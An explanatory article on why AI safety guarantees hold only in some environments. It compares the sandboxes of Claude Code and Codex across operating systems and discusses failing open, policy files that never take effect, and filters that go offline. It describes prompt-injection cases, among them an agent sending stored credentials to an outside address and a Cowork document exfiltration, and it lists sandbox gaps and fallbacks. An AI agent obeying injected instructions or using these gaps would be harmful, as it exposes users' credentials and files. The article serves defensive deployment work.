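# Safety guarantees that hold only in some deployment environments

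## What does it mean for a safety guarantee to depend on its environment?

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a claim that the system will not, or cannot, do a stated thing if stated conditions hold. Many of these conditions concern the system's environment: the operating system, chips, software versions, settings, network and hosting service around the model. Developers check a guarantee in one environment, but their customers run the system in many others, where some of the conditions may not hold.

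Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a simple example. It uses a language model to write code and run commands on a developer's computer, and it has a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses those commands can reach. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox works on macOS, Linux and WSL2 (a Linux system that runs inside Windows), but commands on native Windows run without it. Suppose two developers use the same settings file, with the sandbox switched on, but one runs Claude Code on a Mac and the other runs it directly in Windows. The sandbox restricts commands only on the Mac. On the Windows computer, permission rules can still block a command from starting, but a command that does start can reach whatever its user can reach.

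A sandbox acts on a program from outside, while a guardrail checks what goes into or comes out of a model. A guardrail can be a classifier that screens requests, a content filter on the answers, or a refusal that the model learned in training. A monitor is a person or program that watches a system's actions or records for harm, and it may or may not be able to stop what it sees. For example, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, administrators of Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work, can retrieve logs of the agent's activity only after the fact, which is not live monitoring.

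An inference engine is the software that loads a model's weights and generates its output. Common ones are vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. The serving stack is the engine together with the chips, compilers, routing and settings used to run the model. An integrator is an organisation that builds a product or internal system on a model or agent that someone else supplies. A tested configuration is the exact combination of hardware, software versions and settings on which the supplier checked its claims. Integrators matter here because their own configuration usually differs from the tested one.

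### The guarantee as a conditional

A guarantee stated in full has the form "if assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ all hold, then property $P$ holds". Engineers call this an assume-guarantee contract. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If $A$ is the set of behaviours in which the assumption holds and $G$ is the set in which the guarantee holds, the agent meets its contract when all its possible behaviours lie in $G \cup \overline{A}$.

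The $\overline{A}$ in that formula contains every behaviour in which the assumption fails, so all of those behaviours count as compliant. If the policy service supplies bad data and the agent pays out far too much, the agent has not broken the contract. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) write in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that in classical reasoning of this kind, any violation of the assumption makes the guarantee vacuous. They would prefer contracts whose guarantees weaken in proportion to the violation, but that requires measuring how far a behaviour has strayed from the acceptable ones, and nobody yet has a suitable measure for the plans that language models produce.

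This is why a test in one environment is weak evidence about another. A successful test of $P$ on a machine where every assumption is true supports the conditional, but the conditional does not settle whether $P$ holds on a machine where $A_2$ is false. $P$ may still hold there for an unrelated reason (perhaps the company runs the whole agent inside a virtual machine), but the only way to know is to check $P$ on that machine.

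Take Claude Code's sandbox again, and let $P$ be the property that a shell command run by the agent cannot write outside the working directory, a temporary directory and any folders the user has added. Three assumptions come to mind at once:

1. The operating system supports the mechanism that does the confining.
2. The machine has the helper software that the mechanism needs.
3. The sandbox setting is on.

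The guarantee holds only when all three assumptions are true. It holds on a Mac with the setting on. A Linux server with the setting on but without the packages bubblewrap (which isolates files) and socat (which relays network traffic) fails the helper-software assumption. A fresh installation on any machine fails the assumption about the setting, since the sandbox is off by default. Native Windows fails the operating-system assumption, so the guarantee doesn't hold there even with the setting on.

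A team that tests only on Macs will never exercise the helper-software assumption, because macOS has the mechanism built in and needs no additional packages. The team could pass every test and remain unaware that the assumption exists. The list of three assumptions is also incomplete. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, a default security policy prevents bubblewrap from creating the isolated spaces it depends on until an administrator adds an exception, so a machine can satisfy all three assumptions as written and still lack a working sandbox. By default, the agent may also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, subject to the permission rules, so $P$ needs a further assumption that this option is off or that nobody approves its use. Anthropic's advice for checking a particular machine doesn't rely on the list. The user asks the agent to attempt a few things that the sandbox should block, such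 as creating a file in the home directory, and sees whether they fail.

A mathematically proven safety guarantee still depends on assumptions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an agent must attach a machine-checkable proof to every action, and a program called the Airlock runs the action only if the proof is correct. The paper proves that the agreed constraints hold for every possible agent, even a malicious one. This result rests only on assumptions about the agent's surroundings. The parties must trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does. They must also use evidence from the hardware to confirm that the running software is the version they agreed on.

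### Four ways to lose a guarantee

In the simplest case, the mechanism is absent, as on native Windows or a Linux machine without bubblewrap. Its absence is easy to confirm once someone thinks to check.

A mechanism can also be present but weaker. Bubblewrap cannot start in its normal form inside an unprivileged container (a packaged environment that lacks certain administrative powers). A Claude Code setting lets it start anyway by reusing part of the container's file system, but this exposes information about running processes that the normal form would hide. Anthropic warns that the setting "considerably weakens security" and recommends it only where the outer container already provides the isolation. An inventory that records "sandbox: on" will show the same entry for both forms.

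Coverage can shrink while strength stays the same. On Linux, an optional filter blocks Unix sockets, which are channels between programs on one machine. Without the filter, the sandbox still starts and confines files and network traffic, but those channels stay open. Coverage can also be narrower from the start than the name suggests. The sandbox applies to shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's file-editing tools and the separate programs that connect it to outside services run outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore advises against relying on this sandbox alone for fully unattended work, and lists alternatives that enclose the whole program. An integrator who reads "the agent runs in a sandbox" and thinks the sandbox contains the whole agent is wrong about $P$, even if every assumption is true.

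The loss of a safety guarantee is hardest to notice when nothing has changed in name but the model behaves differently. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same open-weight models on different inference engines, holding the weights, hardware and decoding settings constant. For one small reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, they also measured vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to talk a model out of its refusals. Vulnerability differed by 8.9 percentage points depending on the engine alone. This figure comes from one seven-billion-parameter model and one set of prompts, so it should not be applied to larger models, but it does show that the weights alone do not determine how often a model refuses. Pape and colleagues describe a "deployment gap" between the stack on which researchers validate a model and the stack on which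 it later runs.

### Failing open, failing closed, and weakening silently

When a protection is unavailable, a system can either continue without it (failing open) or stop (failing closed). Claude Code fails open by default. If its sandbox cannot start because the platform is unsupported or a package is missing, the agent runs commands without it. If the failIfUnavailable setting is enabled, the program exits at startup instead.

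MITRE's public catalogue of software and hardware flaws lists failing open as a design weakness, *CWE-636*, and defines it as falling back to a state less secure than other available options. According to the entry, designers usually do this because they want the product to "fail functional", which keeps administration and support costs down. At the least, it gives administrators a false sense of security. The motive is understandable, because if an organisation sets failIfUnavailable for everybody, developers on native Windows cannot start the agent at all. Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Cowork, which originally ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so any failure of that machine at startup made the product unusable. The company moved the agent's main loop outside and kept code execution inside, so that the agent could still respond and help the user find the fault.

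A silent weakening is a loss of protection that produces no error or warning visible to the people relying on it. It overlaps with failing open, but a protection can also fail open with a visible warning. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a guide from May 2026, Claude Code showed a warning before it fell back to unconfined commands. A developer at the keyboard would see that warning, so for that developer the failure was open but not silent. A security team that had told its managers "our coding agents run in a sandbox" would not see it, and nobody would if the agent ran unattended overnight. Whether a weakening is silent therefore depends on who is relying on the protection and where the message goes.

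Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) helps explain why such losses last. It recommended that systems deny access by default and list the exceptions, because mistakes are then easier to detect. A mistake in such a system tends to block something that should have been allowed, and an annoyed user soon reports it. If a system instead allows everything except what it lists, a mistake tends to let something through, and nobody notices in normal use. A protection that goes missing after a move to a new machine is hard to notice for the same reason. The agent still works, often with less friction than before, so users have nothing to complain about.

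### Hard limits and statistical protections

Some protections are hard limits that the operating system or the hardware enforces on every action in their scope. The sandbox on the Mac is one example. macOS applies the limits to the running process, so they hold regardless of which command the model chose to run or what persuaded it to. Other protections are statistical, meaning they make bad outcomes less frequent but still possible. These include trained refusals, classifiers and most guardrails. Anthropic says such measures shape what an agent tends to do, not what it is capable of doing.

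In Anthropic's May 2026 figures for a benchmark of prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that the agent reads), attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. Anthropic also reported that a classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions before they run catches about 83% of those in which the agent oversteps its task. Protection that works well on average can still do almost nothing in a particular situation. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code an innocent-looking prompt that included an instruction to send stored credentials to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the legitimate user, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limiting the environment,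 by blocking network traffic and keeping credentials out of the agent's reach, would have helped.

"The guarantee holds" can mean two different things. For a hard limit, it means that $P$ is true on every run as long as the assumptions are true. A single counterexample refutes that claim and shows that either the mechanism has a flaw or an assumption was false. For a statistical protection, it means that failures stay below some rate for some population of inputs on some tested configuration. One failure doesn't refute this claim, because the claim already includes the 17% failure rate. A rate is nearly meaningless without the number of attempts, as the difference between 0.1% and 5–6% shows.

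Hard limits and statistical protections need different checks in a new environment. One blocked write is good evidence that a sandbox is active on a machine, though not that it covers every route. But one refused request is hardly evidence that a model's failure rate has stayed the same. If the rate had risen from 0.1% to 1%, a hundred independent trials would still show no failures about 37% of the time. Hard limits tend to disappear all at once when an assumption fails, whereas statistical protections can drift by a few percentage points, which no individual user would notice. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that if an integrator updates or replaces the model, the structure of the contract carries over, but someone must estimate the probabilities again from fresh runs.

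Hard limits are not always better, because they guarantee exactly $P$, and $P$ may not be what people wanted. For example, Claude Cowork's sandbox allowed network traffic to Anthropic's servers, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could lead the agent to upload a user's documents to those servers, into an attacker's account. The upload did not violate the limit on destinations. Anthropic fixed this by allowing only requests that carry the session's own credentials.

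Most deployed systems use both sorts of protection, so a change of environment that weakens one part can weaken the whole system. Bensalem and colleagues consider a system that is safe only if three layers all work, with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. Even if the layers do not fail independently, the system is safe with probability at least $p_1 + p_2 + p_3 - 2$. If each layer works with probability 0.99, this bound is 0.97. If a move to a different serving stack lowers one layer's probability to 0.90, the bound falls to 0.88, and making the other two layers perfect would raise it only to 0.90.

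## Is an AI agent's sandbox equally strong on macOS, Linux and Windows?

An AI agent's sandbox is not equally strong on all three, because a sandbox on a developer's computer relies on the operating system's tools for confining programs. These tools differ in what they can restrict and what setup they need. macOS has a suitable one built in. Linux has several, which usually need an extra package and sometimes a change to the system's security policy. Windows has nothing that fits a coding agent directly, so OpenAI built its own Windows sandbox for its coding agent, Codex. Anthropic's Claude Code still runs commands on native Windows without a sandbox.

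### Seatbelt on macOS, and three kernel features on Linux

On a Mac, both agents use Seatbelt, Apple's framework for restricting programs. The agent starts each command under a profile, a set of rules about what the command may do, such as write under a given folder or open a network connection. macOS enforces these rules on the command and any program it starts. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex chooses the profile to match the user's selected mode, such as read-only or writing within the project folder. Claude Code's profile blocks every network connection except one to a proxy outside the sandbox, which compares the requested host name with a list of allowed domains.

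Seatbelt, which Claude Code's sandbox uses on macOS, needs no installation, but a setting can weaken the sandbox. By default, the sandbox blocks Apple Events, the messages Mac programs use to control one another. This breaks some tools that open an application or log in through a browser. The setting allows these messages again, but Anthropic warns that it removes the isolation of code execution, because a sandboxed command can then launch other applications outside the sandbox.

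Linux developers combine several features of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Namespaces give a process a private view of part of the machine, such as its own arrangement of folders or its own network. A small program called Bubblewrap can use them to run a command with only the project folder writable and no connection to the outside network. Seccomp filters system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. It suits blanket bans, such as preventing a command from opening Unix sockets. Landlock lets a process permanently restrict its own access to files, using rules attached to folders, without a private view of the disk. Its rules only grant access, so to allow a folder but protect one part of it, a tool must grant access to the other parts separately. landstrip, an open-source sandboxing tool for all three operating systems, does this on Linux.

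Bubblewrap works for an ordinary user only if the system lets ordinary users create namespaces. Ubuntu's restriction on this can stop Claude Code's sandbox, and it affects Codex too. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Ubuntu 25.04 needs only the standard bubblewrap package, while on Ubuntu 24.04 an administrator may also have to load an additional security profile. If that doesn't help, OpenAI's last suggestion is to switch off the restriction for the whole machine, which gets the agent's sandbox working but removes a protection that covered every other program.

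How Codex is sandboxed depends on its version as well as the operating system. Codex supported WSL1, the older form of Linux on Windows, until version 0.115, when OpenAI moved the Linux sandbox to bubblewrap. Bubblewrap needs kernel features that WSL1 lacks. In June 2026, *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) still described the Linux sandbox as Landlock plus seccomp, whereas OpenAI's documentation gives bubblewrap plus seccomp as the default. An integrator who relied on Holmwood's description would check for the wrong kernel feature.

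### How OpenAI built a sandbox for Windows

David Wiesen writes in OpenAI's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex had no sandbox on Windows when he joined the team in September 2025. Users could either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or give the agent full access and approve nothing.

The team considered and rejected three existing Windows tools. AppContainer, the system's native sandbox, enforces a real boundary, but it suits applications whose needs are known in advance, while a coding agent starts shells, Git, Python, package managers and whatever else the task requires. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, can run arbitrary software and isolates it well. But it is a separate desktop, and Codex has to work directly on the user's files with the user's own tools. Windows Home also doesn't include it.

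The remaining candidate was Mandatory Integrity Control, which assigns trust levels to programs and files and stops a program from writing to anything above its own level. If OpenAI had run Codex at the low level and relabelled the project folder to match, any low-trust program on the computer could have written to the project.

So the team built a sandbox out of more basic parts. Each Windows process carries a token that states under whose identity it runs, and each file has an access control list that names the identities allowed to read, change or run it. OpenAI created an artificial identity that belongs to no person, and gave it write access to the project folder and any other folders the user had configured. Codex then ran commands with a write-restricted token, which makes Windows perform two checks before a write. The user must have permission, and so must at least one identity on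 a list attached to the token. The list contains the artificial identity, the current login session and Everyone, a built-in group. Leaving explicit denials aside, a command can write to a file $f$ only if

$$U(f) \land \bigl(S(f) \lor L(f) \lor E(f)\bigr),$$

where $U(f)$ means that the user may write to $f$, and $S(f)$, $L(f)$ and $E(f)$ mean the same for the artificial identity, the login session and Everyone. For a typical document outside the project, $U$ is true and the other three are false, so the write fails. OpenAI also explicitly denied the artificial identity write access to a few sensitive folders inside the project, including the one where Git keeps its records.

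This limited file writes effectively and needed no administrator rights. Restricting network access was harder because an ordinary user generally cannot add rules to Windows Firewall. Codex instead changed the settings that common tools use, so that their traffic went to a dead address, and placed dummy versions of some remote-access programs where the shell would find them first. Wiesen calls the result "only advisory". It stopped many everyday tools, but a program could ignore the settings, and plenty of harmless programs would do so because they contain their own networking code. On a Mac, a program that ignores the proxy settings gets no connection.

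Administrator rights alone would not have solved the problem, because Windows Firewall cannot match a rule to the artificial identity in a token. A rule for the user's account would have cut off the user too, and a rule for Python would have blocked every Python program on the computer. OpenAI therefore runs the commands under separate accounts. During setup, Codex now requests administrator approval and creates two local users. Firewall rules block all outbound traffic from one, and Codex uses the other for commands that are allowed to reach the network. Commands still run with a write-restricted token, but $U(f)$ now refers to the new account's permissions.

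Separate accounts made it harder to read files, because Windows doesn't normally let one user read another's profile folder. The setup program grants the new accounts read access to a list of commonly used locations, working through it in the background. Wiesen describes the list as best-effort. If a folder is missing from it, a command that needs that folder fails, so the user finds out and can add it. The design is also slower to adjust than Seatbelt, because Codex can generate a different profile on macOS but may have to rewrite permissions across a large folder tree on Windows.

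### The two Windows modes today

Codex users can still choose either design. OpenAI calls the one with separate accounts "elevated" and the earlier one "unelevated". Vaughan (2026), who documents Codex for developers, listed the same two modes in July 2026, with elevated recommended. Both modes limit writes through access control lists. The elevated mode differs mainly in using separate accounts and firewall rules, and in needing an administrator's approval.

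OpenAI's setup guide, *Windows*, says that Codex falls back to the unelevated mode if it cannot finish the stronger, elevated setup. This can happen because the user declined the administrator prompt, or because the computer blocks new local accounts, firewall changes or the type of login that the sandbox accounts need. Company policies often impose such restrictions, so a policy meant to protect a laptop can leave the agent on it with the weaker network limit. OpenAI recommends asking the IT department to allow the elevated setup and treats the unelevated mode as a stopgap.

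The guide also says that native Windows is faster than WSL2 "while keeping the same security", but that can be true only of the elevated mode, because the guide calls the unelevated mode weaker. The sample configuration in *Agent approvals & security* selects the unelevated mode and lists the elevated mode as the alternative in a comment, so a developer who copied it unchanged would get the weaker protection.

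Even the elevated mode depends on how the computer is set up. Codex may warn that the Everyone group can write to certain folders, which the sandbox then cannot fully protect. Everyone is on the token's list, so in the formula above $E(f)$ is true for such a folder and the second check succeeds, even though nobody granted the artificial identity access. Removing the broad permission, where other software doesn't need it, and running the setup again fixes the problem.

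### Claude Code's differences between platforms

Anthropic said in its May 2026 documentation that it planned to support the sandbox natively on Windows. For now, it still advises using WSL2, a container or a virtual machine on Windows hosts. Meanwhile, Claude Code has become easier to run natively, because Anthropic announced that from spring 2026 it no longer required Git for Windows and could use PowerShell instead. Developers therefore have less reason to install WSL2, the Linux layer in which the sandbox would work.

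WSL2 can pass a command to Windows over a Unix socket, and the resulting program runs on the Windows host. In May 2026 Anthropic stated without qualification that sandboxed commands could not launch Windows programs this way. It now says the sandbox can block the socket only if the optional seccomp filter is installed. Either the behaviour changed or the earlier statement left out this condition. In both cases, a company that recorded the earlier statement should install the filter and test again.

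Other differences appear when developers share one settings file across Macs and Linux machines:

- A sandboxed command may need to reach a test server elsewhere on the same computer. On a Mac, one setting permits this, but it opens every local port, including those of services that require no password. On Linux the setting has no effect, because each command has a private local network. The developer has to run the command outside the sandbox, where neither the file limits nor the network limits apply.
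- Git connections over SSH work from the Linux sandbox once the user allows the host. They fail on a Mac. Switching to HTTPS solves the problem. Some developers may instead exclude Git's network commands from the sandbox, and those commands can then contact any host.
- Claude Code can mask a file of credentials. On Linux, commands see a copy with a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real secret into approved requests. On a Mac, commands cannot read the file at all. If the user supplies a pattern to locate the secret and it matches nothing, the default on Linux is to leave the real file readable, while on a Mac the file stays blocked as long as file isolation is on. A stricter option closes this gap.

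macOS is safer in the last case and more exposed in the first, so there is no simple ranking of the platforms. The exclusions for Git and for local servers are also easy to overlook. People add them to fix a tool that stopped working, and may leave them in the settings long afterwards.

Running an agent in a container can weaken or disable its Linux sandbox on any host. Claude Code has a setting that starts bubblewrap in a weaker form. If a container blocks features that Codex's sandbox needs, OpenAI tells users to turn off that sandbox and configure the container as the boundary, which leaves the container as the only barrier. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could then send out anything inside the container, including the user's Codex credentials, and recommends this arrangement only for trusted code.

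### What the sandbox leaves out on every platform

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead, so a sandbox setting that stops sandboxed commands from reading a folder doesn't stop the Read tool. The sandbox's list of allowed domains also doesn't limit the tool that fetches web pages. Local MCP servers, which connect the agent to databases and other services, run with the user's full access, as do command hooks, which Claude Code runs automatically at set points in a session.

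These gaps are the same on a well-configured Mac as on Linux. A user can close them by running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime. The runtime, still a research preview, is a separate package that applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to an entire program. The Codex sandbox covers somewhat more, since OpenAI says it applies to the agent's built-in file operations as well as the commands the agent starts.

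Both agents' sandboxes restrict reading much less than writing. By default, commands can read files almost anywhere on the computer. In Claude Code this includes stored passwords and keys, unless the user lists the files to protect, because the product has no built-in list of credential files. The network limit therefore not only blocks downloads but also keeps a command that has read a secret from sending it away. This makes the advisory network limit in Codex's unelevated mode a more serious weakness.

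The table compares the two agents' local sandboxes.

| | macOS | Linux and WSL2 | Native Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex: mechanism | Seatbelt | bubblewrap and seccomp | Write-restricted tokens and access control lists; elevated mode adds separate accounts and a firewall |
| Codex: requirements | None beyond macOS | Permission to create namespaces; OpenAI advises installing bubblewrap | Administrator approval for elevated mode |
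| Codex: network block | Enforced | Enforced | Enforced in elevated mode, advisory in unelevated |
| Claude Code: mechanism | Seatbelt | bubblewrap; seccomp filter optional | None |
| Claude Code: requirements | Sandbox switched on | Sandbox switched on, bubblewrap and socat installed, permission to create namespaces | Must use WSL2, a container or a virtual machine |
| Claude Code: file tools, MCP servers and hooks | Outside the sandbox | Outside the sandbox | No sandbox |

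### The same rule can have different effects

A shared policy format can hide these differences. Anthropic's sandbox runtime automatically blocks writes to certain dangerous files, such as Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs by itself. On macOS the runtime checks for these files at each write, but on Linux it builds the list of files to block only once, at launch. If the agent downloads a second repository halfway through a session, the hooks in that repository are therefore protected on macOS but not on Linux. Anthropic advises Linux users to review anything the session created.

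Landstrip accepts part of the same policy format, but its differences between platforms are nearly the reverse. If a policy forbids writes to every file whose name matches a pattern, landstrip checks each write on Linux, but on macOS it uses a list of matching files made at startup. On Windows it does not enforce the rule at all. Which platform has the stronger sandbox therefore depends on how each tool's developers used the operating system, and knowing that a product "uses Seatbelt" is not enough to predict what it will block.

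Microsoft is now trying to provide a common layer. In *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), it introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) and promised that Windows would enforce a developer's constraints "consistently at runtime". GitHub's Copilot command-line agent already uses MXC. Holmwood read the source code and found that the default Windows option chooses among three kinds of isolation according to what the computer supports. On older Windows versions, it also omits two newer restrictions on user input, because those versions would otherwise reject the request. These choices are reasonable for an early preview, but they mean that identical policy files can produce different protection. In June 2026, Microsoft wrote in its notes that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently." According to a log of code changes compiled by Navigara, OpenAI's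 developers added an option to prefer MXC for Codex in September 2026 but left it off by default.

Differences between file systems can also make a safeguard weaker on some operating systems, even when the sandbox is the same. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, protected certain configuration files with a case-sensitive check of file names. File systems on Windows and macOS commonly ignore letter case, so the check could miss a protected file. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025), a prompt injection in versions up to 1.6.23 could change those files and so run an attacker's code on the user's computer. Version 1.7 fixed this and, according to the security company Lakera, standardises file paths and ignores letter case when comparing them. Cursor's command-line agent had the same weakness, according to GCVE (2025).

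On a case-sensitive Linux disk, the original check worked as intended, so tests run only there would have passed. The weakness came from checking the file's name instead of the file itself. Windows access control lists avoid this particular mistake because they are attached to the file and apply however a program spells the file's name.

### Native sandboxes or one virtual machine?

A product can avoid most of these differences by running the agent's code in the same environment for every user. The claude.ai chat service runs Claude's code on Anthropic's servers, in a container protected by gVisor, a layer that handles a program's system calls so that few of them reach the real kernel. The user's operating system then doesn't matter. But the code can't access the files and tools on the user's computer, which a local coding agent needs.

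Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel and can access only the folders that the user or the product has connected. Anthropic uses Apple's virtualisation framework on macOS and Microsoft's equivalent on Windows. Cowork therefore enforces a boundary around code on native Windows, which Claude Code does not. Anthropic chose the stronger design because an office worker can't be expected to judge a shell command in a permission prompt.

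The main argument for native sandboxes is convenience. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, and that its runtime avoids the overhead of a container. A native sandbox also lets the agent work directly with the developer's own files and tools. OpenAI rejected Windows Sandbox because it doesn't allow this. Fewer prompts may also improve safety. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of prompts, and it says people pay less attention to each one as the number grows.

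The 84% figure measures interruptions, not how much harm the sandbox prevented. It also comes from one company's staff, who are unusually familiar with the product. The benefit doesn't extend to Claude Code on native Windows, where users have no sandbox to replace the prompts and so depend more heavily on human approval, which Anthropic found unreliable. The 93% approval rate gives little reason to trust prompts as the only barrier, although it doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests from a coding agent are probably harmless.

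A virtual machine gives an integrator fewer combinations to test, because the code inside runs on the same Linux system whichever computer hosts it. But of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms, only two would still work if the agent gained full control inside the virtual machine, and both are enforced from outside it, where macOS and Windows still differ. The agent's main loop and local MCP servers now also run outside the virtual machine, the servers partly because some of them need to work with programs on the host. Code inside the virtual machine can still damage any folder the user has made writable, and the isolation prevents a company's security software from monitoring what happens there.

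For a developer who watches the agent on a Mac or a properly configured Linux computer, the native sandbox is probably the better choice, because it enforces real limits and is convenient enough that people will leave it on. A virtual machine becomes more attractive for a company that runs agents unattended on a mixture of Macs, Linux machines and managed Windows laptops. With native sandboxes, the company would have to verify several mechanisms, at least two Windows modes and a growing list of exceptions. A single virtual machine image containing the whole agent and its MCP servers is harder to set up, but it lets the company make one claim about what the agent can reach, provided that the company also checks the shared folders and network rules on each type of host.

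## What happens when a protection cannot start or cannot be reached?

A company that has picked a sandbox for each kind of computer must still decide what the agent should do if the sandbox won't start. The same decision arises if an online content filter is down, or if the agent can't reach the server to download its company's policy. In each case, the software can either carry on without the protection (fail open) or stop (fail closed).

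Vendors often design their products to fail open so that they keep working, and many individual developers would make the same choice, since they have work to do and can watch the agent themselves. But a security team has usually promised other people something, such as that no agent on a company laptop can write outside its project folder, and a single laptop without a sandbox makes that promise false.

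### A fleet of 1,000 machines

Suppose a company has switched on Claude Code's sandbox on 1,000 machines: 700 Macs, 200 Linux machines and 100 that run native Windows. The sandbox does not start on the Windows machines or on 40 Linux machines that lack a package it requires. On those 140 machines, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. An inventory of settings would still show it switched on for all 1,000.

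If the company also sets failIfUnavailable to true, Claude Code exits at startup on those 140 machines. It never runs unprotected there, but 140 people cannot use it. Anthropic suggests this setting for organisations that require sandboxing as a security gate. When administrators put it in their centrally managed settings, developers cannot override it.

The company can also set different policies for different operating systems. Settings delivered by Anthropic's server apply to every user in the organisation, so this requires device-management software or a local settings file. The table shows what happens under several policies. The last row assumes that the Windows users move to WSL2 with the required packages installed.

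| Policy | Sandbox running | Agent runs without sandbox | Agent cannot start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 860 | 140 | 0 |
| Strict setting everywhere | 860 | 0 | 140 |
| Strict setting on macOS and Linux only | 860 | 100 | 40 |
| The same, with the missing packages installed | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Strict setting everywhere, packages installed, Windows users on WSL2 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The strict setting is most useful for finding the 40 Linux machines, which need only a routine installation. Under the default, the company might never learn about them. The Windows machines are a harder problem, because their users have to change how they work.

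The default is less risky than it might seem from the figure of 140. Claude Code can approve commands automatically because they are sandboxed, but commands outside the sandbox go through the ordinary permission rules. A developer on one of the 140 machines may therefore see more prompts than a colleague on a Mac. Those prompts give some protection, but not much if people approve nearly everything. In the mode that bypasses permissions, unsandboxed commands generally run without a prompt, so the fallback removes the main remaining barrier.

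The strict setting also covers only a sandbox that cannot start. In some containers, bubblewrap is installed but doesn't work, so each sandboxed command fails. The agent may then retry the command outside the sandbox. Depending on the permission mode, a person or a classifier decides whether to allow the retry, or it runs without review. A rule that already allows the command also allows the unsandboxed retry without a new prompt. Anthropic's recommended configuration for organisations therefore turns off these retries as well. Commands that someone has explicitly excluded from the sandbox still run outside it.

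### Policies that never take effect

A protection can also be missing because the instruction to use it was unreadable or never arrived. Companies control GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, through a file of managed settings. The file can, for example, require a sandbox or forbid bypass mode, in which the agent acts without asking for approval. In September 2026, GitHub released a validator for these settings because malformed JSON (the file's text format) and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". The changelog entry is quoted in *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, a guide by the consultancy Convective. Programs commonly reject a whole JSON file over one misplaced comma, so a typing error in a rule about plugins could also remove the requirement for a sandbox. The developer would see no sign of this, except perhaps that the agent could do more than before.

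A valid policy file also has to reach the computer. GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* warns that if a company distributes the file itself, the policy doesn't restrict machines that never receive it. Some products may not read the file even when it is present. When GitHub (2026) extended managed settings to its desktop app and cloud agent in July, it told administrators that any client outside their policy "is a gap". In September, GitHub (2026) added diagnostics to Copilot for JetBrains code editors that let users check whether their own device has detected the policies and is enforcing them. These diagnostics can reveal failures that a validator cannot, but only if someone opens the menu to check.

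When Copilot's command-line agent can't start a required sandbox, the result depends partly on how the requirement was delivered. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, an unsupported computer can reject the requirement if it came from GitHub's server. If the company delivered it through device-management software or a local file, it remains in force, and sandboxed commands fail. An administrator can remove this difference by combining the requirement with Copilot's failIfUnavailable setting, which blocks the model and all its tools if Copilot cannot enforce the policy.

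When a policy server can't be reached, a tool can keep using the last policy it downloaded. Copilot's command-line agent and desktop app normally keep a downloaded policy for an hour and can fall back to an older copy if a download fails. The older copy will usually be right, but it won't include restrictions added since it was downloaded. Administrators can instead require a fresh download at every startup, which means users need a network connection to begin work. If that download fails, the command-line agent and desktop app restrict the affected operations, while VS Code blocks Copilot's features until a download succeeds.

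When that requirement comes from the server, a new computer cannot apply it until it has downloaded the policy. GitHub advises administrators who want the requirement to apply from the first startup to deliver it through device management or a local file.

Software may also be unable to interpret a single entry in a policy, and it may then either apply the restriction or drop it. Copilot's command-line agent logs the problem and disables bypass mode if it doesn't recognise the value that controls that mode. In Claude Code's list of forbidden network destinations, an ambiguous IPv6 address (the newer, longer form of internet address) blocks every destination it could refer to, but an entry that can't be interpreted at all blocks nothing. Anthropic provides a diagnostic command that lists unreliable entries, which is worth running after any change to the list.

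### Filters that run as online services

Content filters often run as separate services, so they can be unavailable while the model is working normally. Google's Model Armor, for example, screens customers' prompts to Google's hosted models and the models' answers. Customers put their screening settings in a template, which exists in particular regions. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a request fails with an error if the platform routes it to a region that lacks the customer's template, but if Model Armor itself isn't available in the region, the platform processes the request without screening it.

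Promptfoo, which makes testing tools for AI applications, says in its guide *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* that the platform can also skip screening when Model Armor is down, unreachable or has certain internal errors. A normal answer therefore doesn't prove that the filter ran. Customers have to enable Google Cloud's logging service to see the screening results, and Promptfoo advises them to count skipped checks separately from checks that found no problem.

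To estimate how much a short outage matters, suppose an application receives a million requests a day, one in 10,000 of them harmful, and its filter catches 90% of the harmful ones. These numbers are invented but plausible. With the filter always running, 10 harmful requests get through each day. If the filter is unavailable 0.1% of the time, at random, and the application fails open, about 1,000 requests a day go unscreened. They include 0.1 harmful requests on average, of which the filter would have caught 0.09. If the application fails closed instead, about 1,000 requests fail each day, nearly all of them harmless.

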